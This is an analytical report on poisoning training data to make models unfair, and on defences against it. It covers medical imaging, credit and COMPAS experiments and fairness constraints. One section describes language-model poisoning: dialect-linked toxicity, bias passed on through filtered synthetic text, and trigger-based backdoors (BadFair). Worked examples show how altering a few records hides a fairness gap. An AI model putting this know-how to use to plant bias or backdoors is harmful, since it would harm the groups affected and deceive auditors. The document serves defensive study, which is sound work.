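A finding of "no significant change" doesn't establish that nothing changed. Kulkarni and colleagues trained each model five times, and a moderate difference can easily fail to reach significance with so few runs. Women made up 41% of the test patients, so if the model misses many more ill women, the overall rate of missed diagnoses has to rise noticeably unless it misses fewer ill men. The claim that the attack is undetectable is more convincing for patients aged 0 to 20, who made up 8% of the test set.

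When half of this age group's positive labels were false, the model still missed a smaller share of the group's cases than of all patients' cases, by about 4 percentage points. When three quarters were false, it missed a larger share, by about 5 points. The two shares are equal somewhere in between. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that an attacker could stop there and leave the group worse off than before, with no gap for a tester to find.

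All three network designs tested were most vulnerable to attacks on the 0–20 age group. Attacks on women or men also carried over to two large X-ray collections not used in training, so a hospital that bought such a model could import the bias. Attacks on the youngest patients didn't carry over, but those collections contain hardly any young patients.

A very small group was hard to target, as in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues. The training data contained about 430 images of girls and women aged 0 to 20. Changing the labels on these images had almost no effect on this group relative to other patients, but it increased missed diagnoses among boys and men of the same age.

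*Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports a similar experiment with lung scans, in which models predicted cancer from numerical summaries of the scans. The attacker randomly reversed the cancer labels of between a quarter and all of the patients of one sex. When the models used the original summaries, the equalized odds gap between the sexes widened as the attacker reversed more labels. The gap never exceeded 0.046 when the researchers first removed much of the demographic information from the summaries.

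But patients can be harmed even when the gap is small. If a model can't tell the sexes apart, false labels for one sex will distort its predictions for both, so the gap stays small.

### Language models

Two recent experiments with language models also altered training data, but neither gives clear evidence that general ability stayed intact.

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, further trained existing models on ordinary questions and answers mixed with toxic, stereotyped answers to prompts written in African American English. With about 5% of the data poisoned, one model's toxicity score rose from 5.3 to 35.1 for prompts in African American English. For the same prompts in standard English, it rose from 0.8 to 4.5.

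The results were erratic. A smaller model scored 23.8 on African American English after training on 200 poisoned examples and about 4,000 clean ones. With 200 poisoned examples and 15,000 clean ones, it scored 66.1, although the poisoned share was much lower. The larger model scored only 2.4 with that second mix, less than before any poisoning. Abbas and colleagues show that a few hundred examples can produce a large difference between dialects, but not that they do so reliably. They didn't measure general accuracy.

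In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied text that one language model writes to train another. The first model had a stereotypical bias against a group, and it wrote stories and computer code. Filters removed any text that mentioned the group. Models trained on the remaining stories or code still became more biased against the group. Training on mathematics problems had no meaningful effect, perhaps because a correct solution leaves little room for anything else.

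This attack needs no records that look false, so a person who reads the data won't find it. But the attacker supplied all the text for the additional training, which is far more control than the malicious adversary has. Cho and colleagues also say the models' general abilities hardly changed, but they leave the unit of their test results unclear, so the largest loss could be either about a tenth of a percentage point or about twelve points.

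*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) reports that earlier fairness attacks on text classifiers often reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Its attack avoids most of this loss by making the bias appear only when a text contains a hidden trigger.

### The experiments side by side

The next table converts budgets to α where the published figures allow it. The overall losses for Gupta and colleagues are the estimates calculated above.

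| Attack | Principle | Data | Model | α | Change in accuracy | Change in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solans and colleagues | Adjusts false records step by step | COMPAS | Logistic regression | About 5–30% | Modest fall; sometimes obvious above about 20% if the attacker doesn't know the model | Demographic parity gap widens |
| Mehrabi and colleagues, influence | Strengthens the link between group and decision | German Credit, COMPAS, drug use | Classifier that separates cases with a boundary | Up to 50% | Depends on the attacker's chosen weight | Widest gaps in their comparison |
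| Mehrabi and colleagues, anchoring, as tested by Chan and Tong | Imitates real people but gives them the opposite outcome | German Credit, COMPAS, drug use | Four common types | 50% | From +2.5 to −7.0 points | Equalized odds gap: −0.12 to +0.34 |
| Chan and Tong | Makes group a shortcut to the outcome | German Credit, COMPAS, drug use | Four common types | 50% | −4.4 to −41.9 points | Equalized odds gap: +0.16 to +0.83 |
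| Gupta and colleagues | Reverses labels in a subgroup that makes up 3% of the data | Adult, CivilComments, CelebA | Largest neural network tested | 2% | About −0.8 to −2.4 points overall | Accuracy in the subgroup: down by up to 25–80 points |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Labels ill patients in one group as healthy | Chest X-rays | Image-recognition network | Below 6% (ages 0–20) or 44% (women) | No significant change in overall performance | More missed diagnoses in the group |
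| Abbas and colleagues | Pairs a dialect with toxic answers | Questions and answers | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | About 5% | Not measured | Toxicity: +29.8 for African American English, +3.7 for standard English |
| Cho and colleagues | Passes on a stereotype through harmless-looking text | Stories and code | Three families of language model | 100% of the additional training data | Small according to the text, but the unit is unclear | More bias against the chosen group |

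None of these experiments matches the example for Theorem 4, in which an attacker who controls 1% of the records adds 0.24 to the equal opportunity gap without changing accuracy. The attack by Gupta and colleagues comes closest. It used a similar share of the records, harmed the group more severely and reduced accuracy slightly. The attack on the youngest X-ray patients is also close. Both attacks concentrated on a group that made up less than a tenth of the data, as the theory would suggest.

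Several of the other attacks used poisoning budgets that only a main supplier or an insider could have, so their results are weak evidence of what a smaller attacker could achieve.

### Real cases

None of these studies reports a real case in which someone poisoned training data to make a model unfair. The researchers carried out every attack themselves, mostly on public datasets. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that such attacks are feasible in practice and could escape immediate detection, but they don't cite an example.

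The absence of reported cases is weak evidence that none has happened. A successful attack would look like ordinary bias, which has many innocent causes. In radiology, for instance, false labels also come from automatic labelling tools, disagreements between doctors, and clinicians' own biases. An institution that discovers a fairness gap in its model can't tell from the gap alone whether someone caused it deliberately.

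## Decide whether to train with a fairness constraint

None of the models in those experiments had a fairness constraint. With one, the learner considers only classifiers whose gap on the training data is within some tolerance, and returns the most accurate of them. An adversary who falsifies groups or outcomes in that data can therefore make an unfair classifier meet the constraint, or a fair one violate it. Training without a constraint avoids this weakness, but does nothing to correct any unfairness already in the bank's records.

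### How 186 altered records hide a gap

Suppose the bank trains on 10,000 records with the same proportions as the loan example. Without a constraint, it gets the same classifier, which approves 90% of the applicants who would repay in the larger group and 70% of those in the smaller one. A strict equal opportunity constraint would rule out this classifier.

Now an adversary changes the group recorded for 186 people. All of them belong to the smaller group and repaid their loans, but the classifier refuses them all.

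| People who repaid | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, true records | 3,600 | 400 | 90% |
| Smaller group, true records | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Larger group, altered records | 3,600 | 586 | 86% |
| Smaller group, altered records | 700 | 114 | 86% |

The measured gap falls from 0.20 to zero, although the classifier makes the same decisions as before and its gap on new applicants is still 0.20. The outcomes in the data haven't changed either, so the classifier still has the lowest training risk, and the learner returns it. The bank gets the model it would have had without a constraint, along with a measurement that makes it look fair.

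Falsifying outcomes also works. If the adversary changes "repaid" to "defaulted" for 222 of the 300 repayers whom the classifier refuses, the smaller group's measured approval rate rises to 90%. The classifier's training accuracy also rises, from 88% to 90.2%, because the records now match those 222 refusals.

An adversary who can only add records needs many more. Equalising the two rates would take at least about 980 false records, or 8.9% of the enlarged dataset. The classifier would also misclassify about 640 of them, so the learner might prefer a different classifier.

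Checking a second fairness measure, demographic parity, would reveal part of the manipulation, because the 186 changes only reduce the demographic parity gap in the training data from 10 percentage points to 4.8.

### The least an adversary must change

*Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) calculates the smallest share of the data that an adversary must alter to make a constrained learner return a classifier the adversary has chosen. This adversary can change outcomes and groups but not applications. Unlike the malicious adversary, it chooses which records to alter. The learner has unlimited data and computing power, and accepts only classifiers with an equal opportunity gap of exactly zero.

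Let p and q be the fractions of the population who are qualified members of group 0 and whom the target refuses (p) or approves (q). Let r and s be the same fractions for group 1. The adversary must alter at least this share of the data:

C = |ps − qr| / max(p + r, q + s)

In the loan example, p = 0.03, q = 0.07, r = 0.04 and s = 0.36. C is therefore 0.008/0.43, or 1.86%, which gives the 186 records in the table.

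Jo and colleagues also prove an upper bound with a two-step attack. The adversary first alters outcomes until the target is the most accurate classifier, then alters groups until the target looks fair. If the target is already the only classifier with the lowest risk, the adversary can skip the first step and change only groups. The two bounds are then equal, so the adversary needs to change exactly a share C.

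For other targets, the bounds can be far apart. If the target is the classifier that the constrained learner would have chosen anyway, the adversary doesn't need to change anything. The upper bound is still positive, though, if some unfair classifier is more accurate than the target.

In the loan example, C also equals the difference between the smaller group's approval rate and the overall rate among qualified people (0.16), times the smaller group's qualified share (0.10), divided by the overall rate (0.86). If the qualified share were 2% and the other numbers stayed the same, the adversary would have to alter only 0.37% of the records. A constraint is therefore easiest to defeat when it protects a small group.

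Jo and colleagues tested the attack on 6,000 synthetic records, changing the group in 3.2% of them. Plain logistic regression was 88% accurate, with a fairness gap of 0.19. The researchers measure the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate, so their figures are smaller than ordinary equal opportunity gaps.

| Fair learner | Accuracy and gap, clean data | Accuracy and gap, altered data |
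|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraint during training | 79%, 0.05 | 85%, 0.14 |
| The learner of Celis and colleagues | 81%, 0.06 | 88%, 0.19 |
| FR-Train, which also uses a clean validation set | 79%, 0.03 | 82%, 0.08 |

All three learners became more accurate under attack, so checking accuracy alone would have made the attack look like an improvement. The learner from Celis and colleagues was designed to handle false group entries, but it ended up as unfair as plain logistic regression. Even random changes to the recorded groups raised its gap to 0.18.

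No learner in the table became less fair than plain logistic regression. If an attack only cancels the fairness constraint, the bank is no worse off than if it had trained without one.

### Attacks that turn the constraint against the model

A constrained model can do worse than an unconstrained one if the adversary wants to make it less accurate rather than less fair. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) designed such attacks in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*. They trained logistic regression on COMPAS and Adult, with constraints on the equalized odds gap. In their weaker attack, the adversary only chooses which real records to add, and the records keep their true outcomes. In the stronger one, it can also reverse the outcomes.

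The table gives the COMPAS results for the weaker attack, averaged over 100 runs. The adversary added one poisoned record for every ten clean ones (α = 9.1%). Accuracy and gaps were measured on clean test data.

| Largest gap allowed in training | No attack | Attack designed for unconstrained models | Attack designed for constrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 93.7%, gap 0.21 | 87.6%, gap 0.26 | No exact figures given |
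| 0.10 | 94.0%, gap 0.11 | 81.5%, gap 0.19 | 80.6%, gap 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 93.5%, gap 0.06 | 78.0%, gap 0.30 | 73.1%, gap 0.37 |
| 0 | 87.4%, gap 0.07 | 70.8%, gap 0.27 | 71.6%, gap 0.53 |

With the fairness constraint's tolerance set to 0.01, the constrained model lost 20 points of accuracy under the attack designed for constrained models, while the unconstrained model lost 6 points under its own attack. The constrained model also ended up less fair, with a gap of 0.37 versus 0.26.

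The decision depends largely on whether the adversary expects a constraint. Under the attack designed for unconstrained models, the loosest constraint still gave a fairer model than no constraint. When that attack could also reverse outcomes, all three constrained models were fairer than the unconstrained one, with gaps of 0.13 to 0.25 instead of 0.28, but they were less accurate.

The attack puts most of the added records in the smallest combination of group and outcome. On COMPAS, this combination made up 7.2% of about 2,111 clean training records, or roughly 150 people. The adversary added about 211 records, mostly of this kind, so the false records could outweigh the genuine ones. Training without a fairness constraint can leave a few hundred unusual records misclassified. Training with a constraint has to equalize the groups' error rates, which it does partly by increasing errors in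 the larger group. In these experiments, accuracy fell most for the larger group.

These attacks would be hard to miss, since anyone with a reliable test set and a rough idea of what accuracy to expect would notice a fall from 93.5% to 73.1%. The results show that a constraint can make a model both less accurate and less fair, but not that it can make a model less fair while accuracy stays the same.

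The way Chang and colleagues prepared the data also makes the size of the effect uncertain. They kept only the 60% of COMPAS records that were easiest to predict, which raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 66.6% to about 94%. They then put the difficult records into the adversary's pool, making up 2,112 of its 2,639 records. The adversary could therefore add real cases of a kind the clean training data lacked. In ordinary data, the model would already have learned from such cases.

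On Adult, adding real records did less damage. No model lost more than 3.4 points of accuracy, and with a tolerance of 0.10 the gap didn't grow. But the stricter constraints failed even when Chang and colleagues chose the added records at random and reversed their outcomes. The gap rose to 0.24 for tolerances of 0.01 and 0, compared with 0.08 for the unconstrained model.

The choice of fairness measure also matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) attacked models with equalized odds constraints and models with demographic parity constraints, using the same kind of filtered COMPAS data and the same poisoning budget for both. In the attack below, the adversary added real records chosen only to increase unfairness.

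| Constraint | Tolerance | Gap without attack | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.12 | 0.108 | 0.126 |
| Equalized odds | 0.05 | 0.082 | 0.185 |
| Demographic parity | 0.12 | 0.175 | 0.195 |
| Demographic parity | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.099 |

In Van and colleagues' experiments, tightening the equalized odds constraint made the attacked model less fair, while tightening the demographic parity constraint made it fairer. This fits Blum and colleagues' worst-case results, in which poisoning reduces accuracy less under demographic parity than under equalized odds. However, even on clean data, the model was only 77% accurate under the strict demographic parity constraint, compared with 95% under equalized odds. Van and colleagues did not include an unconstrained model, so their results help with choosing a constraint but not with deciding whether to use one.

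### Two constraints under the same attacks

Constraints that pursue the same kind of fairness can also fail in different ways. In a 2025–26 master's thesis at Louvain, *Robustness of Fairness-Constrained Classification under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ruiz Guinazu repeated the attacks of Solans and colleagues and of Jo and colleagues on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records and law school records.

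The thesis compares plain logistic regression with two versions that aim for demographic parity. One limits the statistical link between a person's group and their distance from the decision boundary, the line that separates approvals from refusals. The other, called MaxEnt, limits the link between a person's group and their predicted probabilities.

Solans and colleagues' attack adjusts false records step by step, and was tested with false records equal to 1%, 5% and 15% of the training set. At 15%, the boundary model's average demographic parity gap rose from 0.074 to 0.215, while its accuracy stayed about the same. MaxEnt's gap was 0.063, but its accuracy fell, for example from about 80% to 73% on the law school records. MaxEnt's failure is safer for a bank that monitors only accuracy, because the bank would notice it.

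The attack of Jo and colleagues, which changes only recorded groups, did succeed against MaxEnt. At the strictest tolerance, it raised the average gap from 0.063 to 0.187, while accuracy tended to rise slightly. At the loosest tolerance, it added only 0.044. Neither constrained model was consistently fairer than the other under this attack.

Neither attack had a statistically significant effect on plain logistic regression. Ruiz Guinazu concludes that the vulnerability comes entirely from enforcing fairness. The attack on recorded groups could not have changed the plain model, because that model doesn't use the recorded groups in training.

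The conclusion is too strong for the other attack, because in the earlier experiments this attack and others made plain logistic regression less fair. The thesis optimised only one poisoning point in each run, which may have made its version of the attack weaker.

Plain logistic regression had an average gap of about 0.235 on the clean data, larger than either constrained model's average gap under attack. The attacks removed most of the boundary model's advantage, but they didn't make it less fair than plain logistic regression.

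The thesis's description of the attack on recorded groups also has a problem. When group 1 has the higher approval rate, altering the records that the written procedure selects would widen the measured gap instead of closing it. If the code follows that description, the thesis tested a different attack from the original in those cases.

### Biased records that a constraint can correct

The case for a fairness constraint is strongest when the records are biased but nobody has chosen the errors to defeat the constraint. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that training with an equal opportunity constraint can then recover the classifier that is most accurate on the true population, so the constraint can improve accuracy as well as fairness.

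Suppose the best possible rule is wrong about 20% of people in each group, and half of each group would repay. The bank's archive has lost 80% of the records of repayers in the smaller group, at random. Of 2,000 original records from that group, these remain:

| Smaller group | Rule approves: repaid | Rule approves: defaulted | Rule refuses: repaid | Rule refuses: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
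| Before the loss | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| After the loss | 160 | 200 | 40 | 800 |

On the remaining records, the best rule makes 240 errors in this group, while refusing everyone makes 200. If a learner can use a separate rule for each group, as Blum and Stangl assume, it would refuse this whole group when trained without a fairness constraint.

An equal opportunity constraint prevents the learner from refusing everyone in the smaller group. The best rule satisfies the constraint because it still approves 160 of the 200 remaining repayers, or 80%, the same rate as in the larger group. Refusing everyone in the smaller group would require refusing every repayer in the larger group too. If the larger group has 8,000 records, refusing all of them adds 2,400 errors there and avoids only 40 in the smaller group, so the learner does better by keeping the best rule.

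Let r be the smaller group's share of the population, η the error rate of the best rule, and β the probability that a repayer's record survives. The constraint recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

This always holds if the smaller group makes up less than half of the population and the best rule is wrong in fewer than a third of cases. Blum and Stangl prove a similar result for archives that list some repayers as defaulters, and for archives with both problems.

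Other constraints recover less. Equalized odds works if records are missing but fails if outcomes are wrong, and demographic parity fails in both cases. For example, if half of each group would repay but the archive has lost half of the smaller group's repayers, even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, because it approves a third of the smaller group's remaining records and half of the larger group's. A bank therefore can't choose demographic parity just because it held up best against Van and colleagues' attacks.

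The proof assumes that the two groups have the same base rate, the best rule's errors are spread evenly, and the bank has unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and hypothesis space, provided that the most accurate classifier in that space is already fair and meets a robustness condition, and that the bias stays within certain limits.

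These results depend on bias affecting all of a group's repayers equally. Random losses leave the approval rate among the remaining repayers unchanged, but an adversary can choose which records to remove. Suppose it deletes 640 of the 800 repayers whom the best rule approves and none of the repayers it refuses. The rule then appears to approve only 160 of 360 repayers in the smaller group, or 44%, compared with 80% in the larger group. The constraint now excludes the best rule, even though the adversary removed fewer records than the random loss did. Chang and colleagues make the same objection to applying these results to deliberate attacks.

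### When to use a constraint

An equal opportunity constraint is the better choice if the bank mainly suspects historical bias, has reason to believe the groups' true base rates are similar, and gets its group records from a source the data supplier can't alter. False outcomes in the training data could still skew the model, but an adversary could no longer hide a gap by changing people's recorded group.

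The constraint is also more useful if a plausible adversary can alter much less than the share C. In the loan example, changing the group in 100 of 10,000 records would reduce the measured gap from 0.20 to 0.10, so a strict constraint would still exclude the classifier. C is only a guide, because a looser tolerance makes the gap easier to hide and the bank may have to calculate C from data that someone has already altered.

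Training without a fairness constraint is safer if the number of records the supplier could add or alter is close to the number of genuine records in the bank's smallest combination of group and outcome. This is especially true if the alternative is a strict equalized odds constraint. If the bank still wants a constraint, a looser tolerance is safer, since poisoning usually did the most damage under the strictest constraints. False group entries can't affect a model trained without a constraint and without group as an input, but false outcomes and invented applicants can.

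If neither description clearly fits, the bank can train one model with the constraint and one without, then compare them. An unusually large drop in accuracy under the constraint is one warning sign of poisoning. Poisoned data can widen the model's fairness gap, and a strict constraint has to remove the whole gap, which can require many extra errors. In Chang and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, the unconstrained model had a gap of 0.54 on the poisoned training data, compared with 0.30 when they added random records instead.

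If a fairness constraint changes almost nothing, the unconstrained model may already be fair, or someone may have altered the records to make it look fair. You can't tell which from the training data.

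## Obtain data that can be trusted

The impossibility proofs assume that the learner has only one dataset of unknown quality. If it also has a trusted sample, meaning records whose origin and correctness someone has checked independently, it can compare the dataset with that sample.

In the example for Theorem 4, the check has to establish each applicant's group, since the outcomes in the false records are correct.

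### How many records to verify

At α = 1%, 0.505% of applicants provide tax returns and another 0.505% provide accountant's letters. The chance that n randomly chosen applicants include nobody with a tax return is (1 − 0.00505)^n, which falls below 5% at n = 592. In the proof, either document is enough to settle the question, so only half as many applicants are needed.

| Records the bank verifies | Average number until one is useful | Number for a 95% chance of a useful one |
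|---|---|---|
| Random new applicants, if only tax returns are useful | 198 | 592 |
| Random new applicants, if either document is useful | 99 | 296 |
| Random records from the poisoned dataset | 50 | 149 |
| Only records with one of the documents | 1 | 1 |

Checking the poisoned dataset takes fewer checks than checking new applicants because the adversary has doubled the number of records with these documents. A false record is as informative as a genuine one if the check shows that it is false.

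A bank can find the records worth checking without knowing about the attack. It can train several classifiers that fit the data about equally well and verify the records on which they disagree. Only records on which two classifiers disagree affect which of them makes fewer errors. In the example, h0 and h1 disagree on 2,000 of the 100,000 records, and all 2,000 contain one of the documents.

In real data, both groups would send both documents, so a single record would not be enough. Suppose 80% of tax returns come from one group, and the bank wants to know which. The majority among seven verified tax returns gives the right answer about 97% of the time. To find seven, the bank would have to check about 1,400 applicants at random, on average.

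Targeted checks can't replace random ones entirely, because they give no estimate of α and miss false records on which all the candidate classifiers agree. A bank also usually can't train on the verified records alone, because there are too few of them. If P10 is 2%, a random sample of 300 contains only about six qualified members of group 0.

### Training with a small clean set

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, combine a small clean set with a larger doubtful one. They train three models together:

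- A classifier predicts the outcome.
- A fairness model tries to work out each person's group from the classifier's prediction.
- A robustness model tries to distinguish training records, paired with the classifier's predictions, from clean records, paired with their true outcomes.

The classifier learns to be accurate while making the other two tasks as hard as possible. If false outcomes distort its predictions, those predictions stop resembling the outcomes in the clean set, and the robustness model can detect the difference. FR-Train also gives more weight to training records that the robustness model rates as clean.

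In the tests below, the attacker reversed outcomes in one group, amounting to 10% of the training data. The clean set was 5% as large as the training data. The ratio is the lower approval rate divided by the higher, as in the four-fifths rule.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy, clean and poisoned data | Ratio, clean and poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Fairness constraint | 68.2%, 61.2% | 0.777, 0.794 |
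| COMPAS | Reweighting to correct biased labels | 67.1%, 67.1% | 0.866, 0.838 |
| COMPAS | FR-Train | 67.6%, 67.0% | 0.838, 0.846 |
| Adult | Fairness constraint | 82.6%, 80.1% | 0.825, 0.741 |
| Adult | Reweighting to correct biased labels | 82.5%, 79.2% | 0.825, 0.760 |
| Adult | FR-Train | 82.4%, 80.9% | 0.828, 0.847 |

FR-Train performed well on Adult, but on COMPAS the reweighting method did equally well without any clean data. The FR-Train figures also somewhat overstate its typical performance. Over ten repeated runs, its accuracy on poisoned data averaged 65.3% on COMPAS and 79.6% on Adult.

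The attack aimed to reduce accuracy, so these results don't show how FR-Train performs under an attack on fairness. Jo and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment in which they falsified group labels. FR-Train's gap grew less than the gaps of the two fair learners that had no clean data. FR-Train has no proven limit on the damage an attack can do.

The clean set can be too small to help. In a test on 2,000 synthetic records, a clean set 5% of that size was enough. One with only about two records (0.1%) made the results worse until Roh and colleagues reduced the robustness model's influence.

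Using the clean set to remove the poisoned data before applying a fairness constraint can result in lower accuracy than applying the constraint alone. On the synthetic data, accuracy was 52.9% with both steps and 76.0% with only the constraint.

To show that a clean set is affordable, the researchers paid online workers three cents per answer to predict outcomes from people's records, and averaged up to eleven answers per record, for a cost of at most 33 cents each. The workers were about as accurate as a trained model, which was right only 66% of the time on COMPAS. Even so, FR-Train did almost as well with these labels as with the true outcomes.

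This is a cheap defence against false outcomes, but it wouldn't help in the example for Theorem 4, because the workers judged outcomes and did not check anyone's group. A bank would need to confirm group membership with the applicants or with a source that the supplier can't influence.

### Selecting records without a clean set

*Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021) presents a later method designed to work without verified records. It starts from trimming, a common cleaning technique that keeps only the records the model fits best during training, on the assumption that the others are false. However, of the groups defined by outcome and gender in COMPAS, the model fitted the smallest one worst throughout training, so trimming would mainly discard genuine records of people in that group.

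Their method therefore limits how much of the selected data each combination of outcome and group can supply. It goes through the records from best to worst fit and skips any that would exceed a limit. After each pass, it raises the limit for groups that the model serves badly. The method assumes that only outcomes can be false and that the bank knows, or can estimate, what share of them is correct.

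The next table shows results on COMPAS after an attacker reversed 10% of the training outcomes. The gap compares each group's rate with the overall rate, as in the experiment of Jo and colleagues, but here it is calculated separately for each true outcome.

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 50.3% | 0.123 |
| Trimming only | 53.6% | 0.145 |
| Selection with limits for each group | 52.1% | 0.044 |
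| FR-Train, with a validation set as noisy as the training data | 50.2% | 0.073 |
| FR-Train, after trimming that validation set | 53.1% | 0.087 |
| FR-Train, with a clean validation set | 62.0% | 0.074 |

The selection method has the smallest gap, but its accuracy is little better than a coin toss. In the version of COMPAS that Chan and Tong used, a rule that approves everybody would be right 55% of the time and have no gap. Only FR-Train with genuinely clean records produced a model that had a fairly small gap and was clearly more accurate than approving everybody. The clean records added about 9 to 12 percentage points of accuracy.

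On synthetic data, the selection method matched FR-Train without using clean records, with 72.7% accuracy and a gap of 0.064. This makes it a reasonable fallback if false outcomes are the main concern, but it can't solve the two-world problem, where the outcomes are correct and the groups are false.

### Comparing several sources

A bank that buys records from several suppliers can compare the suppliers' data even if it can't verify any of it. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves that such comparisons are enough to protect demographic parity if more than half of the sources are clean and each is large enough, even if an adversary rewrites all the data in the remaining sources.

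For every pair of sources, FLEA adds up three differences:

- the largest difference in measured accuracy that any classifier in the hypothesis space shows between the two sources,
- the largest such difference in the measured demographic parity gap, and
- the difference in group shares.

To estimate how much a classifier's fairness can differ between two data sources, FLEA trains a classifier to favour one group in the first source and the other group in the second. If the sources are alike, no classifier can do both.

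Suppose five lenders supply data and two of them falsify it in the same way. The total difference is 0.05 between any two honest lenders, 0.02 between the two dishonest ones, and 0.60 between an honest and a dishonest one. FLEA scores each lender by its third-lowest total, counting its difference from itself as zero. The honest lenders score 0.05 and the dishonest ones 0.60. FLEA keeps the three lenders with the lowest scores, which are the honest ones. Coordinating doesn't help the two dishonest lenders, because each one's third-lowest total must involve an honest lender.

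If three lenders coordinated, their values would be 0.02 and the honest lenders' would be 0.60. FLEA would then discard the honest data.

Iofinova and colleagues tested ten ways of falsifying data and used unaltered data as a control. Each figure below is the worst result across these tests, so the accuracy and the gap in one cell may come from different attacks. The gap is the demographic parity gap between men and women, in percentage points.

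| Data | Falsified sources | Fair training on all sources | Fair training after FLEA | Fair training on clean sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 of 5 | 66.2%, gap 22.4 | 70.2%, gap 2.1 | 70.3%, gap 1.8 |
| COMPAS | 2 of 5 | 63.1%, gap 21.1 | 65.9%, gap 5.5 | 66.2%, gap 3.8 |
| Drug use | 2 of 5 | 60.0%, gap 27.7 | 64.3%, gap 7.4 | 64.4%, gap 6.4 |
| German Credit | 2 of 5 | 58.0%, gap 21.3 | 65.9%, gap 6.6 | 67.3%, gap 5.6 |
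| US census, by state | 20 of 51 | 71.2%, gap 26.6 | 75.3%, gap 0.6 | 75.3%, gap 0.3 |
| US census, by state | 25 of 51 | 58.2%, gap 26.1 | 74.0%, gap 5.8 | 75.1%, gap 0.4 |

FLEA's results were close to those from training on clean sources alone, even though attackers controlled about 40% of the data or more. These results are much stronger evidence than FR-Train's, because the attacks included false groups, false outcomes and the anchoring attack.

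Real suppliers may be harder to compare. In the first four rows, the sources were random parts of one dataset, so the clean ones differed only by chance, while honest lenders serve different regions and customers. The proof holds only if each clean source's distribution differs from the true population by less than P0/18, which is about 0.6% of the total probability when P0 = 10%. The census results suggest that FLEA can work well with greater differences, but they don't prove it. The attacks also weren't designed to evade FLEA's comparisons.

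FLEA also depends on most of the sources being free of false records. If someone sends a few fabricated applications to every lender, every source is corrupted and the guarantee no longer applies. FLEA can still filter the sources when fairness is measured by equal opportunity, but Iofinova and colleagues have not proved that the result is safe.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

*Fairis* applies a related idea to organisations that train a model together without sharing their records. Each participant reports the equal opportunity gap F of its own model, and the server weights that model in proportion to η − F, where η is a setting slightly above 1. Suppose two participants have gaps of 0.22 and an attacker has a gap of 0.85. With η = 1.01, the weights are proportional to 0.79, 0.79 and 0.16, so the attacker's share falls from a third to 9%. With η = 1.32, it falls only to 18%.

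The paper proves that a larger reported gap always reduces a participant's weight. If the server also limits the size of each update, an attacker can't change the shared model by more than its weight times that limit. In tests on Taiwanese credit data, attackers who stayed within 4 percentage points of normal accuracy received 41% to 54% less weight than under a rule that treated all participants equally.

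This certificate limits influence on the model's parameters, not the final fairness gap. It does not limit the attacker's influence if the honest participants' models are just as unfair. It also assumes that participants report their gaps honestly, which is a serious weakness against data poisoning. Even an honest calculation gives a low gap if someone has falsified the groups in the data, as in the example of the 186 altered records.

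*Fairis* names FairTrade, an earlier method for balancing fairness and accuracy, as the strongest published alternative, but does not compare the two directly. In another team's test on the Adult dataset with one malicious participant, FairTrade kept the disparity to 0.049, compared with 0.442 for a standard fairness-weighting rule.

Another approach removes demographic information from a model's inputs before training. In the lung scan experiment in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, the equalized odds gap approached 1 with the original scan summaries, and removing this information kept it small. A small gap does not necessarily mean little harm to patients.

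### Why deleting unusual records can backfire

General-purpose outlier removal deletes records that look different from the rest. It needs no trusted sample, but poisoned records may look ordinary. In the example for Theorem 4, the dataset contains 500 records for each combination of document and group, so the false ones don't stand out.

Genuine records from a small group often look unusual. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured this on 4,795 bird photographs, in which water birds on land were the smallest group. A common method for finding neglected groups trains a simple model and flags the images it gets wrong. It flagged 98.5% of the poisoned images and 94.6% of the genuine photographs of water birds on land, but only 5% of images from the largest groups. A defence that deleted every flagged image would therefore have removed nearly all of the smallest group along with nearly all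 of the poison.

Outlier detection can treat groups unfairly even without an attacker. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024), every detector tested on simulated data, including those designed to be fair, was prone to treating the disadvantaged group worse. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) examined a dataset of face photographs in which African Americans made up under 15% of the images but many of the outliers. The paper suggests that a neural network with limited capacity learns to represent common features first, so it reproduces the faces of a small group less accurately and flags them as outliers.

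Deleting genuine records can even increase the share of false ones. In the earlier example with α = 5%, the smaller group had 1,900 genuine records and 500 false ones. If a filter removes a quarter of the genuine records and a tenth of the false ones, 1,425 genuine and 450 false records remain, and the share of false records rises from 21% to 24%.

A bank can still use an outlier score to decide which records to verify. If a flagged record is genuine, the bank keeps it in the data and gains a verified record from a group where it probably had few.

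### Collecting records so that fewer are false

Konstantinov and Lampert conclude that provably fair models may require strict data collection practices. The bank should control the share of false records within the smaller group as well as in the whole dataset, because small groups are the easiest to harm.

Recording provenance means noting who supplied each record and who entered its group and outcome. Developers can then compare suppliers and remove one that turns out to be dishonest. Iofinova and colleagues point out that no learner can guarantee a fair and accurate result if it receives the data only after the sources have been merged. A bank that buys a combined dataset should also ask for the source labels.

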